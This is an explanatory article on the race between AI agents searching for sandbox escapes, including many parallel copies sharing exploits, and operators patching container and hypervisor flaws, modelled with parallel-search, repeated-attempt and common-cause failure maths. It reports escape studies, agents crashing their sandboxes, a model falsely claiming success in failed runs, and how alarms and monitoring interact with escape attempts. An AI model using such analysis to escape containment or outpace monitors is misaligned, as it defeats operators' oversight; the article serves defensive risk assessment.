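# Parallel AI agents and the patching of container and hypervisor flaws

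## Containers, hypervisors and the two times being compared

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and reach networks. Nobody can be sure in advance that every command a model produces will be safe, so operators usually confine each agent to a sandbox, which limits what its commands can access. Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. Researchers regularly find flaws in both that let a program escape. Maintainers then publish fixes, and the operators of the affected machines install them at their own pace.

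How well a sandbox holds depends partly on how long it takes to turn a flaw into a working escape and how long the host machines go unpatched. Operators often run many copies of one model at once, and those copies can search for an escape in parallel. Patching takes anywhere from days to years.

### What a container shares with its host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and every other program must send it requests, called system calls, to open a file, send data or start another program. A container is an isolated group of processes (running programs) that shares the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on. On Linux, two kernel features do most of the isolating. Namespaces give the group its own view of files, processes and network connections, and control groups, or cgroups, limit the memory and processor time it can use. The online CRA Guide recommends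 thinking of containers as process sandboxes, not as lightweight virtual machines, because the processes inside are regular processes with restrictions.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and is run by a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor. GCSB's *Virtualisation*, part of the New Zealand government's information security manual, defines a hypervisor as software that lets several "guest" operating systems run on a single physical device. A program that takes over a guest's kernel controls only that virtual machine. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the simulated devices (disks, network cards) that the hypervisor offers to the guest.

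A kernel flaw therefore matters more to a container than to a virtual machine. It can be enough for an attacker to escape a container, whereas an attacker in a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor. Microsoft notes in its container security documentation that a compromised kernel compromises every container sharing it, and the company does not consider the kernel a sufficient boundary between hostile customers on one machine. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues flaws and attack methods, gives the usual reason in its advice to designers of embedded devices, which is that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor, meaning more places where hostile input can reach privileged code. Linux alone has several hundred system calls. Hypervisors have flaws too, but are likely to have fewer.

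Escape means gaining access to the host from inside a container or virtual machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) counts an escape when an agent retrieves the contents of a secret file stored on the host, outside all the container's namespaces. The paper groups its 18 test scenarios by the layer that fails: the orchestrator (software such as Kubernetes that places containers across many hosts), the runtime (the program that sets up and starts each container) or the kernel.

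An agent can escape some sandboxes without exploiting a software flaw. If an operator gives a container nearly full rights over the host, or lets the agent reach the control interface of Docker, a widely used container system, the agent can get out, and no vendor's patch will prevent it. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, an account of the same work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both mistakes alongside unpatched runtimes among the weaknesses that leading models can reliably exploit. Only the unpatched runtimes belong in a comparison of patching and exploit times. An operator who patches perfectly but configures containers carelessly is still exposed, probably to attacks that take less effort.

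### Stronger isolation, and the official advice

Operators who want a container's convenience without the shared kernel have two main options. One is the microVM, a virtual machine with a stripped-down guest operating system, which starts faster and uses less memory than a full virtual machine. Firecracker is a well-known example. An operator can run a container inside a microVM. IDLab Discover's *Trusting your containers* (2023) explains that an attacker who breaks out of that container is still confined to the microVM. The open-source project Kata Containers packages this arrangement so that it behaves like an ordinary container. In Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine, Janet Kuo argued that agents that run generated code or shell commands need this sort of separation, while agents that only summarise text may be fine in standard containers.

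The other option is a user-space kernel such as gVisor, a program without kernel privileges that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. The container still runs on the host's kernel but can reach much less of it.

Marchand and colleagues say that the largest AI service providers typically use microVMs or user-space kernels, whereas much open-source agent software and the tooling on developers' own machines relies on standard Docker containers. The flaws that matter most therefore depend on the deployment. They are kernel and runtime flaws for an agent in a plain container and hypervisor flaws for an agent in a microVM, where the agent usually needs another flaw first to gain control of the guest.

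The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says that agents should always operate in sandboxes, according to Turner's fuller account, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It sets out a scale of compute isolation, from an agent running alongside other software with no isolation to one on dedicated hardware. For particularly risky work, it considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with tools and information downloaded beforehand. It also warns that agents could discover and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them and escape, and it encourages operators to use several layers of isolation and check their configurations regularly.

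Neither account includes a required minimum on the scale, whether a hypervisor or any other level. As described in both accounts, the advice lets operators choose the level according to their tolerance for risk. NVIDIA, the chip maker, is more specific in its guidance for agentic tools. It tells operators to use virtualisation (a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine) to keep the sandbox's kernel separate from the host's.

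### How a fix reaches a host

A patch passes through several hands before it protects anything. For a flaw in the Linux kernel or in a container runtime, the usual order is:

1. Report: someone who has found the flaw tells the maintainers, usually in private.
2. Fix in source: a maintainer writes the correction and adds it to the project's source code.
3. Release: the project publishes a new version that contains the correction.
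4. Distribution backport: companies and communities that distribute Linux, such as Red Hat and Debian, copy the correction into the older versions that their users actually run.
5. New image or host build: an operator with many machines builds and tests a new disk image from which hosts will start.
6. Installation: the operator puts the new software on each host.
7. Restart: the host stops running the old code and starts running the new.

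Patching a flaw doesn't always involve every step. A small operator may install packages directly without building an image, and a vendor of a closed hypervisor ships its own updates rather than going through a distribution.

A host with a corrected kernel on its disk remains vulnerable until it reboots, because the old kernel is still running in memory. Live patching, which alters a running kernel, avoids the reboot for some flaws. A reboot interrupts every container on the host, and a hypervisor fix often requires the operator to move or stop every virtual machine there, which is a fair reason to wait for a maintenance window. A container runtime fix is usually easier to apply, since the new program takes effect for the next container it starts.

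Attackers can often see the fix long before the last step. For open-source software maintained in a public repository, they can see it at step 2. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied 18 security fixes in the Firefox browser. Outsiders could read the median fix in the source code for 19 days before Mozilla, Firefox's developer, released a version containing it that ordinary users could install.

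The 19 days are for Firefox, and the figure for container software may be longer or shorter. The Linux kernel, the runtime runc and the open-source hypervisor Xen also have public repositories, so the same kind of gap can open. Their maintainers sometimes narrow the gap by holding back a serious fix until the distributions have packages ready, but a distribution that is slow to backport the fix widens it.

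With closed software such as Windows or VMware's hypervisors, outsiders first see a fix when the vendor releases the corrected program. They have to compare the old and new versions in compiled form, which Xiao and colleagues describe as substantially harder than reading source code. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, with a short advisory for each flaw, so attackers and administrators start on the same day.

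### How a flaw becomes an exploit

An attacker first needs a flaw. If the maintainers do not know of it, someone has to find it by searching the code. If a fix is already public, the attacker can identify the flaw by comparing the code before and after the change, which is called patch diffing.

The next product is usually a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw by crashing the vulnerable program. Xiao and colleagues regard this as one of the hardest steps, because it proves that the attacker has located the flaw, understands what triggers it and can trigger it on demand. A proof of concept gives the attacker no access, whereas an exploit turns the flaw into unauthorised access. For a kernel, that generally means combining several partial footholds and getting past defences that the kernel's developers added to prevent this. Many more attempts reach a crash than reach an exploit,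 so the time to a proof of concept is a poor estimate of the time to an exploit.

The attacker can then reuse the exploit on other hosts. An exploit that works against one kernel build may need adjustment for another, but the hardest thinking is done. Xiao and colleagues list the remaining tasks as finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and resources.

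An ordinary intruder starts outside and needs initial access, perhaps through a stolen password or a flaw in a web application, before they can use a kernel flaw. An agent in a sandbox skips this step because it is already running on the first host. Marchand and colleagues note that in agent deployments the operator grants code execution inside the container by design. In most of their scenarios the agent also has root privileges (an administrator's rights) within the container.

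The usual priorities for patching can therefore mislead. CVSS, the common system for scoring flaws, gives a lower severity to a flaw that an attacker can use only from a program already running on the machine than to a similar flaw that can be reached over the network. This is sensible for most computers, but a host meant for running model-written code has such programs running all day.

An agent that can run code is still some way from escaping. Marchand and colleagues told their agents that escape was the objective and assumed no monitoring and no need for stealth, so their set-up measures agents' ability to escape but not how often they would try. An operator who follows the NCSC's advice would also have logs of the agent's actions and a way to halt it immediately. Those controls can stop an attempt in progress, but they don't fix the flaw.

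### Putting the two times on one clock

The share of hosts exposed to an exploit is the share still unpatched when the exploit first works. Let U(t) be the fraction of affected hosts still vulnerable t days after the fix is released, and let T be the day on which the exploit first works, counted from the same release. The exposed share is then U(T). Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of hosts are still vulnerable ten days after release and 20% after sixty. An exploit that first works on day ten can reach three times as many hosts as one that first works on day sixty.

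U(T) is an upper bound on the damage at time T. The actual damage may be lower because the attacker must still reach each host and some configurations block the exploit. After T, exposure continues along the curve until every host has the fix.

NCSC New Zealand, that country's counterpart to the UK agency, warned in June 2026 that AI is shortening the time between discovery and exploitation and leaving organisations less time to patch. How much attackers gain from this depends on the shape of the curve and when the exploit is ready. While operators are patching quickly, an exploit that is ready a day earlier reaches many more hosts. If patching has stalled, with a fifth of the hosts left unpatched for a year, an exploit in week six reaches nearly as many as one in week two. If the exploit is ready before the patch is released, U(T) is already 100%, so a faster exploit lengthens the exposure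 but adds no hosts.

Time to patch here means the time until the fix is running on a given host, restart included, because a host can receive an update days before it restarts. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as a reference and consider it fairly fast. It typically takes seven days to deliver an update to 90% of a fleet, and it forces a restart only on day 11. On day eight, an administrator who counts deliveries could therefore report 10% of the fleet unpatched while most of it might still be running the old kernel. Each figure for either time also needs a stated starting point.

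An N-day is a publicly known flaw with a patch that some systems have not installed. An attacker can start work on an exploit once the fix is visible, which for an open-source project may be before the fix is released. At the Firefox median, an attacker who needs five days from first seeing the fix has an exploit 14 days before users can install the fix. Until then, the attacker can study the fix, as with an N-day, while all users remain exposed, as with a zero-day.

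A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet, usually because the maintainers don't know about it. The attacker has no patch to work from, so the attacker's time starts with the search for the flaw, which may fail. If the search succeeds, every affected host is vulnerable, however diligent its operator. Patching time starts only when someone reports the flaw, and an attacker who wants to keep it secret won't do that. The unpatched share therefore stays at 100% until somebody else finds the flaw or catches the exploit in use, and the seven steps begin only after that.

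## How running many copies at once changes the time to a first exploit

When many copies of a model search for an exploit at the same time, the attacker can begin on day T, when the first copy succeeds. Adding copies shortens the average wait for that first success, by a lot at first and then hardly at all.

### A simple model of parallel search

Suppose the host has a flaw the model can exploit, and a single copy has a small chance r of succeeding each hour, however long it has been trying. That copy needs 1/r hours on average. If N copies search independently, their chances add up and the first success takes 1/(N r) hours on average, so doubling the number of copies halves the average time.

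Adding copies can't reduce the average time to a first exploit below a minimum, t0, because each copy has to read the relevant code, set up a test system, write an exploit attempt and run it, one step after another. The copies all go through these steps at the same time, so the average time becomes t0 + 1/(N r).

Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) derived this formula in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* for randomised programs that return only correct answers but take an unpredictable time to find them. They showed that running such a program in parallel can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(t0 r). Their predictions for three classic combinatorial problems matched real runs very well up to 100 processor cores but were about 20% off by 256.

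A search for an exploit resembles these programs in that the attacker can test whether the result works. It is less certain that agents' search times follow the same curve. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) notes that the run times of such solvers are sometimes lognormal, with a few runs taking far longer than the rest, and that the gain from running them in parallel is still limited in that case. The exact formula may be wrong for agents, but the gain from adding copies probably does level off.

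Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 0.001 per hour, so one copy searches for 1,000 hours on average, and that t0 is 5 hours. The search starts the day the fix is released, and the operator takes seven days (168 hours) to install it.

| Independent copies | Average time to a first exploit | Chance of an exploit within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 hours (42 days) | 15% |
| 7 | 148 hours (6 days) | 68% |
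| 50 | 25 hours | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | over 99.9% |

Seven copies are enough, on average, to find an exploit before the seven-day patch, and even one copy does so about one time in seven. The search takes 20 hours on top of t0 with 50 copies and one hour with 1,000, so the extra copies save only 19 hours. With 1,000 copies, most of the remaining time is t0.

Finding an exploit sooner also takes more computing in total, because every copy has to run for the five-hour minimum. The single copy uses about 1,000 copy-hours, while the thousand copies use about 6,000.

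### When copies repeat each other's work

Copies of one model have the same weights, so if they also have the same instructions, they are likely to try the same ideas first. A single copy that works for 1,000 hours can keep track of what failed and avoid repeating it, but a thousand copies that start afresh will each try the same failed approaches. The usual correction is to replace the number of copies, N, with an effective number, which is the number of fully independent copies that would take the same time to find a first exploit.

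If overlap reduces the thousand copies in the example to an effective 50, they take about 25 hours instead of 6 to produce an exploit. That is still almost six days before a seven-day patch would arrive, and the attacker has used 25,000 copy-hours. Overlap matters much more when the flaw is hard to exploit. If a single copy would need 100,000 hours, a thousand independent copies would take about 105 hours and finish before the patch, but an effective 50 would take about 84 days and finish long after it.

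Theory gives some idea of how much speed could be lost to duplicated work. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (Fraigniaud, 2015) considers searchers who check an ordered list of places for a treasure. If k searchers divide the list between them, they finish k times as fast as one. If they cannot communicate, the best possible strategy gives a speed-up of (k/4)(1 + 1/k)², which is 9/8 for two searchers and roughly k/4 for many. A thousand copies would then search about 250 times as fast as one. This assumes they follow a strategy designed to limit duplication, and copies that all worked down the list in the same order would be no faster than one.

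Parallel fuzzing provides similar evidence. Fuzzing is a standard method of finding flaws in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Facilitating Parallel Fuzzing with Mutually-exclusive Task Distribution* that most popular fuzzers run several instances at once without dividing the work, so the instances can explore the same code.

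Anthropic ran into a severe case when its own agents worked in parallel to get open-source software to compile. While there were many separate failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Agents searching for an exploit could easily all get stuck on the same obstacle, though they would not overwrite each other's work.

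An attacker can recover much of the loss from duplicated work by giving each copy a different part of the code. The copies could also coordinate. In a separate test, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A forum can stop agents from repeating work, though it might also draw them all to the same promising lead. Later measurements of how much copies overlap help indicate a realistic effective number of copies, which probably varies a lot with the task.

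Most hosts have more than one flaw. The rates at which agents exploit each flaw add together, so the time to a first exploit depends mostly on the easiest one. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same known bugs, but that finding each additional bug in the same time might require doubling the machines again. Their result is about finding bugs, which is only part of making an exploit. If exploits behave similarly, an operator who promptly patches the easy flaws leaves an attacker with flaws that take many times more copies to exploit in the same time.

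### The chance of success in repeated attempts

Researchers usually count attempts instead of hours. An attempt is one run with a fixed budget, and p is its success rate. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% with a hundred attempts and 95% with three hundred.

Marchand and colleagues report that many of their escape runs cost around a dollar each at the prices of the time. At that price, a first exploit would cost about $100 on average if each attempt had a 1% chance of success.

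The formula holds for a single flaw with one value of p, but it gives too high a result when p is an average over flaws with different values of p. If every flaw in a set has p = 0.5, ten attempts at each will succeed on 99.9% of them. If half the flaws have p = 1 and half have p = 0, the average is still 0.5, but ten attempts at each will succeed on exactly half, and more attempts will not raise that share. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average, any spread in p between problems lowers the share solved in repeated attempts, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper bound on that share.

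In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made the best-known measurements of repeated attempts. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. On competition mathematics, the coverage of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

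These models are now far behind the frontier, but the shape of the curve matters more here. Coverage often grew by roughly equal amounts with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is much slower than 1 − (1 − p)^k would suggest.

Several attempts with a weaker model can also cost less than one attempt with a stronger model. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore run many copies of a cheap model.

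High coverage is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best method of choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. An attacker who wants an escape mostly avoids this problem, because reading a file on the host shows that the attempt worked. The model's own claims would be a poor substitute for that test, since Marchand and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed escape runs they examined.

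### Why the curve flattens

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the slow growth. It reanalyzed the data on 128 mathematics problems and added data on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get frontier models to answer. On each problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts was 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt, so the chance of continued failure fell exponentially. The average failure rate over all problems fell much more slowly, following a power law.

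The two fit together if a few problems have extremely small values of p. Repeated attempts solve the easy problems quickly, leaving a tail of hard ones that dominates the average. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the models in the data, had no such tail, since every request eventually got through. Its curve rose faster than a power law.

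For patching, this means the thousandth copy helps mainly with hard flaws. Bay and Yearick calculate that if the share of unsolved problems falls as n^(−α) in the number of attempts n, halving it requires 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. With α at 0.5, each halving takes four times as many attempts. An attacker who wants to exploit most of a year's container flaws must keep multiplying attempts this way, but one who needs only a single escape can stop at the first easy flaw.

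Bay and Yearick also give a formula for an "effective number of samples", n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem. Using it in the search model would be a mistake, because it measures how precisely repeated attempts estimate a model's average score. By that measure, 10,000 attempts at each problem in the Brown data count as about two, even though they solved almost every problem at least once.

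The high correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of a small Llama model on the same 500 mathematics problems. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. Repeated attempts at one short mathematics problem are therefore very nearly independent. If the attempts share a blind spot, p for that problem is low or zero. Agents that work for hours and share notes could be less independent.

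A handful of runs cannot establish how likely a thousand copies are to find an exploit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that if an experiment makes n attempts at each problem, its results alone cannot determine coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, for more than n attempts, however many problems it includes. Researchers can extrapolate by assuming how difficulty is distributed across problems, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

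If each attempt has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw, five attempts will all fail about 95% of the time, but a thousand will almost certainly produce at least one success. Marchand and colleagues made five attempts for each model and task, and they caution that a lack of successes at a given budget does not rule a flaw out.

Single-attempt scores can also mislead in the other direction. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise a model's success rate on one attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on problems with checkable answers.) A new model that escapes more often on the first try is therefore not necessarily more dangerous when an attacker runs hundreds of copies.

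### What limits the number of copies

If the host has no flaw that the model can exploit, p is zero and running more copies does not help. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on competitive programming solved a problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The average time t0 + 1/(N r) therefore applies only to hosts with a flaw that the model can exploit. If there is a 30% chance that a host has no such flaw, the chance of an escape levels off at 70%. A later model may still succeed where earlier ones failed. In tests by Marchand and colleagues, the first set of models solved none of the hardest tasks, but a model released months later, with a larger token budget, solved all of them at least once in five attempts.

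Money and computing capacity also limit N. Model providers cap how much each customer can use per minute, so a thousand copies sharing an allowance meant for fifty will get only as much done as fifty would. An agent already inside a sandbox may have no way to start more copies, in which case N is the number the operator runs. Splitting a fixed budget among too many copies can also be counterproductive, since some of Marchand and colleagues' tasks seemed to need a minimum amount of work within a single run.

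Each copy can also give the attempt away to the operator. If each copy has a chance d of crashing something or setting off an alarm, the chance that at least one of N copies does so is given by the same repeated-attempts formula, 1 − (1 − d)^N. With d at 1%, fifty copies have a 39% chance of causing at least one crash or alarm, and a thousand are almost certain to.

Crashes are one source of such alarms. When Marchand and colleagues extended their runs to 100 million tokens, agents sometimes broke their own sandboxes while trying out exploits, usually early in the run. They describe this as a small risk at each step that adds up over a long run. Across four models, the sandbox stopped responding in 68 of 107 failed runs. Each model made 90 runs, and between 16% and 22% of them failed this way. At a rate of 16%, the chance of at least one such crash in ten runs is above 80%.

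Those agents had no reason to be careful, so a stealthier attacker might crash fewer machines. Some crashes are also more visible than others. In 18 of the 75 cases found across the extended set, the agent brought down the virtual machine that served as the host, which an operator would almost certainly notice. In the others, it damaged the container or the software running it, which might look like an ordinary fault.

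The operator's success depends on whether an exploit or an alarm comes first. Suppose, in the earlier example, that each copy also has a 0.0001 chance per hour of raising an alarm, a tenth of its chance of success, and that a single alarm makes the operator stop every copy. One copy working alone gets its exploit first about 91% of the time. A thousand independent copies do so only about 55% of the time, because they spend a combined 5,000 hours at risk of raising an alarm during the five-hour minimum, when none of them can succeed.

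Overlap makes this worse for the attacker. If the thousand copies search only as well as fifty but can each still trigger an alarm, the exploit comes before any alarm about 20% of the time. This estimate probably favors the operator too much, because copies that repeat each other's steps may also evade the same monitor together. It also assumes that the operator responds immediately. A thousand independent copies need about six hours to find an exploit in this example, so an alarm that nobody reads until the next morning may come too late.

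## What sharing one discovery does to the risk across many sandboxes

The first working exploit gives an attacker control of one host. How many more hosts the attacker can take over, and how quickly, depends on what the hosts have in common and what the agent copies inside them have in common.

### Three reasons sandboxes fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several protections fail together. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) says that such a failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes the coupling as any property that makes several items susceptible to the same cause, such as having the same software, maintenance staff or procedures.

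Three things can let one flaw cause failures across a fleet of agent sandboxes. The first is shared software. If every host runs the same kernel or hypervisor, an exploit for one host works on the others with little change. The second is shared ability. Identical copies of an agent are good and bad at the same things, so if one copy can exploit a flaw, the others probably can too. The third is shared findings, where one copy works out an exploit and the others receive it, perhaps through a forum, a common code repository or a person who pastes it into every prompt.

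Copies of an agent can run on the same software without communicating, and they have the same abilities because they have the same weights. Sharing a discovery does require communication, because it stays in the context of the copy that made it until something transmits it.

If the thousand copies in the parallel-search example run in a thousand identical sandboxes, the first escape comes after about six hours and the patch after seven days. About 150 copies escape before the patch if they cannot communicate, but all thousand could escape on the same day if the first one shares its exploit.

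Blocking communication helps less as the model gets better. If each copy took 15 hours on average to escape, instead of about 1,000, nearly all of them would be out within two days even without communicating.

### The same average and a different worst month

Suppose that each of 1,000 sandboxes has a 1% chance of a breach each month. The average is ten breaches a month, regardless of how the breaches are related. If they are independent, most months have between four and sixteen, and fewer than one month in 500 has more than twenty. The probability of a month with no breaches is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000.

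If a single shared exploit decides the outcome for every sandbox, there is no breach in 99% of months, and all 1,000 sandboxes are breached in the other 1%. In a mixed case, a tenth of each sandbox's risk might come from a shared exploit, with the rest independent of the other sandboxes.

| How breaches are related | Average per month | Months with no breach | Months with all 1,000 breached |
|---|---|---|---|
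| Independent | 10 | 0.004% | practically never |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 10 | 0.012% | 0.1% |
| All of the risk is shared | 10 | 99% | 1% |

The average is enough for an operator whose losses grow in proportion to the number of breaches, but most operators' losses probably grow faster than that. A team that can investigate and rebuild 50 hosts a day can deal with ten breaches in a morning, but a thousand would take it 20 working days, and meanwhile it would have no clean hosts to move work to.

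Shared risk also makes a record without breaches less informative. If breaches were independent, one month without any would be strong evidence that the monthly risk is well below 1%. If the risk is fully shared, the operator's 24,000 sandbox-months without a breach amount to only 24 observations. Two years without a breach would happen 79% of the time at a 1% monthly risk, and about 8% of the time even at a 10% monthly risk.

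### Layers of isolation and the beta factor

Many operators put one sandbox inside another, such as a container inside a microVM, so that an attacker has to break both. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Engineers in the nuclear industry and elsewhere have long distrusted multiplying failure rates this way.

Their most common correction is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It splits each component's failures into those that are its own and those that come from a shared cause. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

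βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 1% and β is 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.000081. Both layers therefore fail together about 1 time in 1,000, which is about ten times as often as if their failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of these joint failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
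| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 330 | 1 in 330 |

When β is 10% or more, a third layer adds almost no protection. An operator would then do better to look for what the existing layers have in common.

The right value of β for a sandbox is hard to determine. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist gives 30% when every factor gets the worst rating. Rausand and Lundteigen also report complaints that the standard's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. These values come from industrial equipment and may not apply to software under attack.

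The layers of a nested sandbox are linked in some obvious ways. A microVM often runs a Linux guest on a Linux host, so both kernels can have the same bug. The same team usually maintains the guest image and the host, and a team that postpones restarting one may well postpone restarting the other. Both layers also depend on the same processor.

An attacker who has broken out of the container can wait inside the guest for a hypervisor flaw. Suppose each layer has an independent 1% chance of being breached each month. If the operator removes intruders by rebuilding every guest monthly, the chance that both layers are breached in a year is about 0.12%. If the intruder can stay, it is about 0.7%. Frequent rebuilding protects against separate breaches that happen one after the other, but does little against a single exploit chain that breaks both layers within hours.

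The beta-factor model assumes that when a common cause strikes, every component fails. That is reasonable for two layers but often too pessimistic for a thousand hosts, some of which will already have the patch. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover the binomial failure rate model, in which shocks hit a group of identical components and each component has some chance of surviving. For a fleet, the shock is a new shared exploit, and each host's chance of failing is U(T), the unpatched share on the day the exploit arrives.

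### Why separately built defences still fail together

The obvious way to reduce β is to use layers that different people wrote. Designers of aircraft and nuclear plants tried this with software. Several teams independently wrote the same program, and the system compared the versions' results or let any one version trigger a shutdown. Identical copies of one program would not help, because they would all have the same bugs.

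Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when such versions would fail independently. Let p be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on a particular input. For that input, two separately written versions both fail with probability p². The system will meet many inputs, though, and p varies between them. Averaging over the inputs gives

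E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

E means the average, and Var means the variance, which measures how much p varies. E[p]² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often unless every input is equally hard. This is true even if the teams didn't copy from each other or attend the same university. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

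Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an example with five possible inputs in *Modelling software design diversity*. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and each causes between 10% and 70% of versions to fail. A single version fails on 0.58% of uses. Two versions both fail on 0.37% of uses, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently.

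Experiments support the theory. Littlewood and colleagues describe the best-known one, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 separately written versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Systems in which three versions voted were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some were considerably worse than some of the single versions.

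The formula also explains how sandboxes can fail together even when the copies inside never communicate. Here flaws take the place of inputs, and p is the chance that one copy exploits a given flaw. Suppose p averages 1% across flaws. If every flaw has p = 1%, two copies facing the same flaw both succeed 1 time in 10,000. If instead one flaw in 50 has p = 50% and the model can't exploit the rest, the average is the same, but two copies both succeed 1 time in 200. Across a thousand sandboxes, most flaws would then lead to no escapes, but one in 50 would lead to about 500.

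Failures of nested layers can be correlated in the same way, because an attacker who can break one layer may be more likely to break the others. Suppose one attacker in 50 can break each layer half the time and the rest can break neither. Each layer then fails against 1% of attackers, and both fail against 1 in 200, even if the two layers share no code. An operator who measured each layer against a mixture of weak and strong models and multiplied the results would get 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times too low.

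Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that are different on purpose, for instance because managers made the teams use different programming languages or test methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance of joint failure becomes

E[p_A p_B] = E[p_A] E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B)

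The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. If it is negative, two versions would be safer together than if their failures were independent. This is a reason to pair sandbox layers that take different skills to break, rather than two products of the same kind.

Counting on a negative covariance would be unwise. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the data from Knight and Leveson's versions gave a positive covariance, and the negative example came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They also point out that a very different method can make matters worse if it produces much less reliable programs. Similarly, a new, little-tested sandbox may differ from a mature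 hypervisor mainly in having more flaws.

These models were made for accidents, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probability still applies to security and that some basic insights from reliability carry over, while acknowledging the common view that redundancy without diversity is useless against a systematic attack. The argument seems right for the formulas above, provided that p describes what attackers try. An average over random inputs would be far too optimistic, because an attacker who finds an input that the defence handles badly will keep using it.

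### The software monoculture debate

People had the same disagreement about diversity in whole computer networks twenty years ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that because most computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, most were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They wanted governments and companies to avoid such a "monoculture", a word borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

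Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why attacks do more harm to popular software. Attackers prefer it because there are more targets, and an infection spreads faster because each new machine it tries to infect is likely to be running the vulnerable product. Both reasons apply to agent sandboxes. An exploit for the kernel that a cloud provider installs everywhere is worth more effort than one for a rare system, and the exploit will usually work on the host of any agent copy that receives it.

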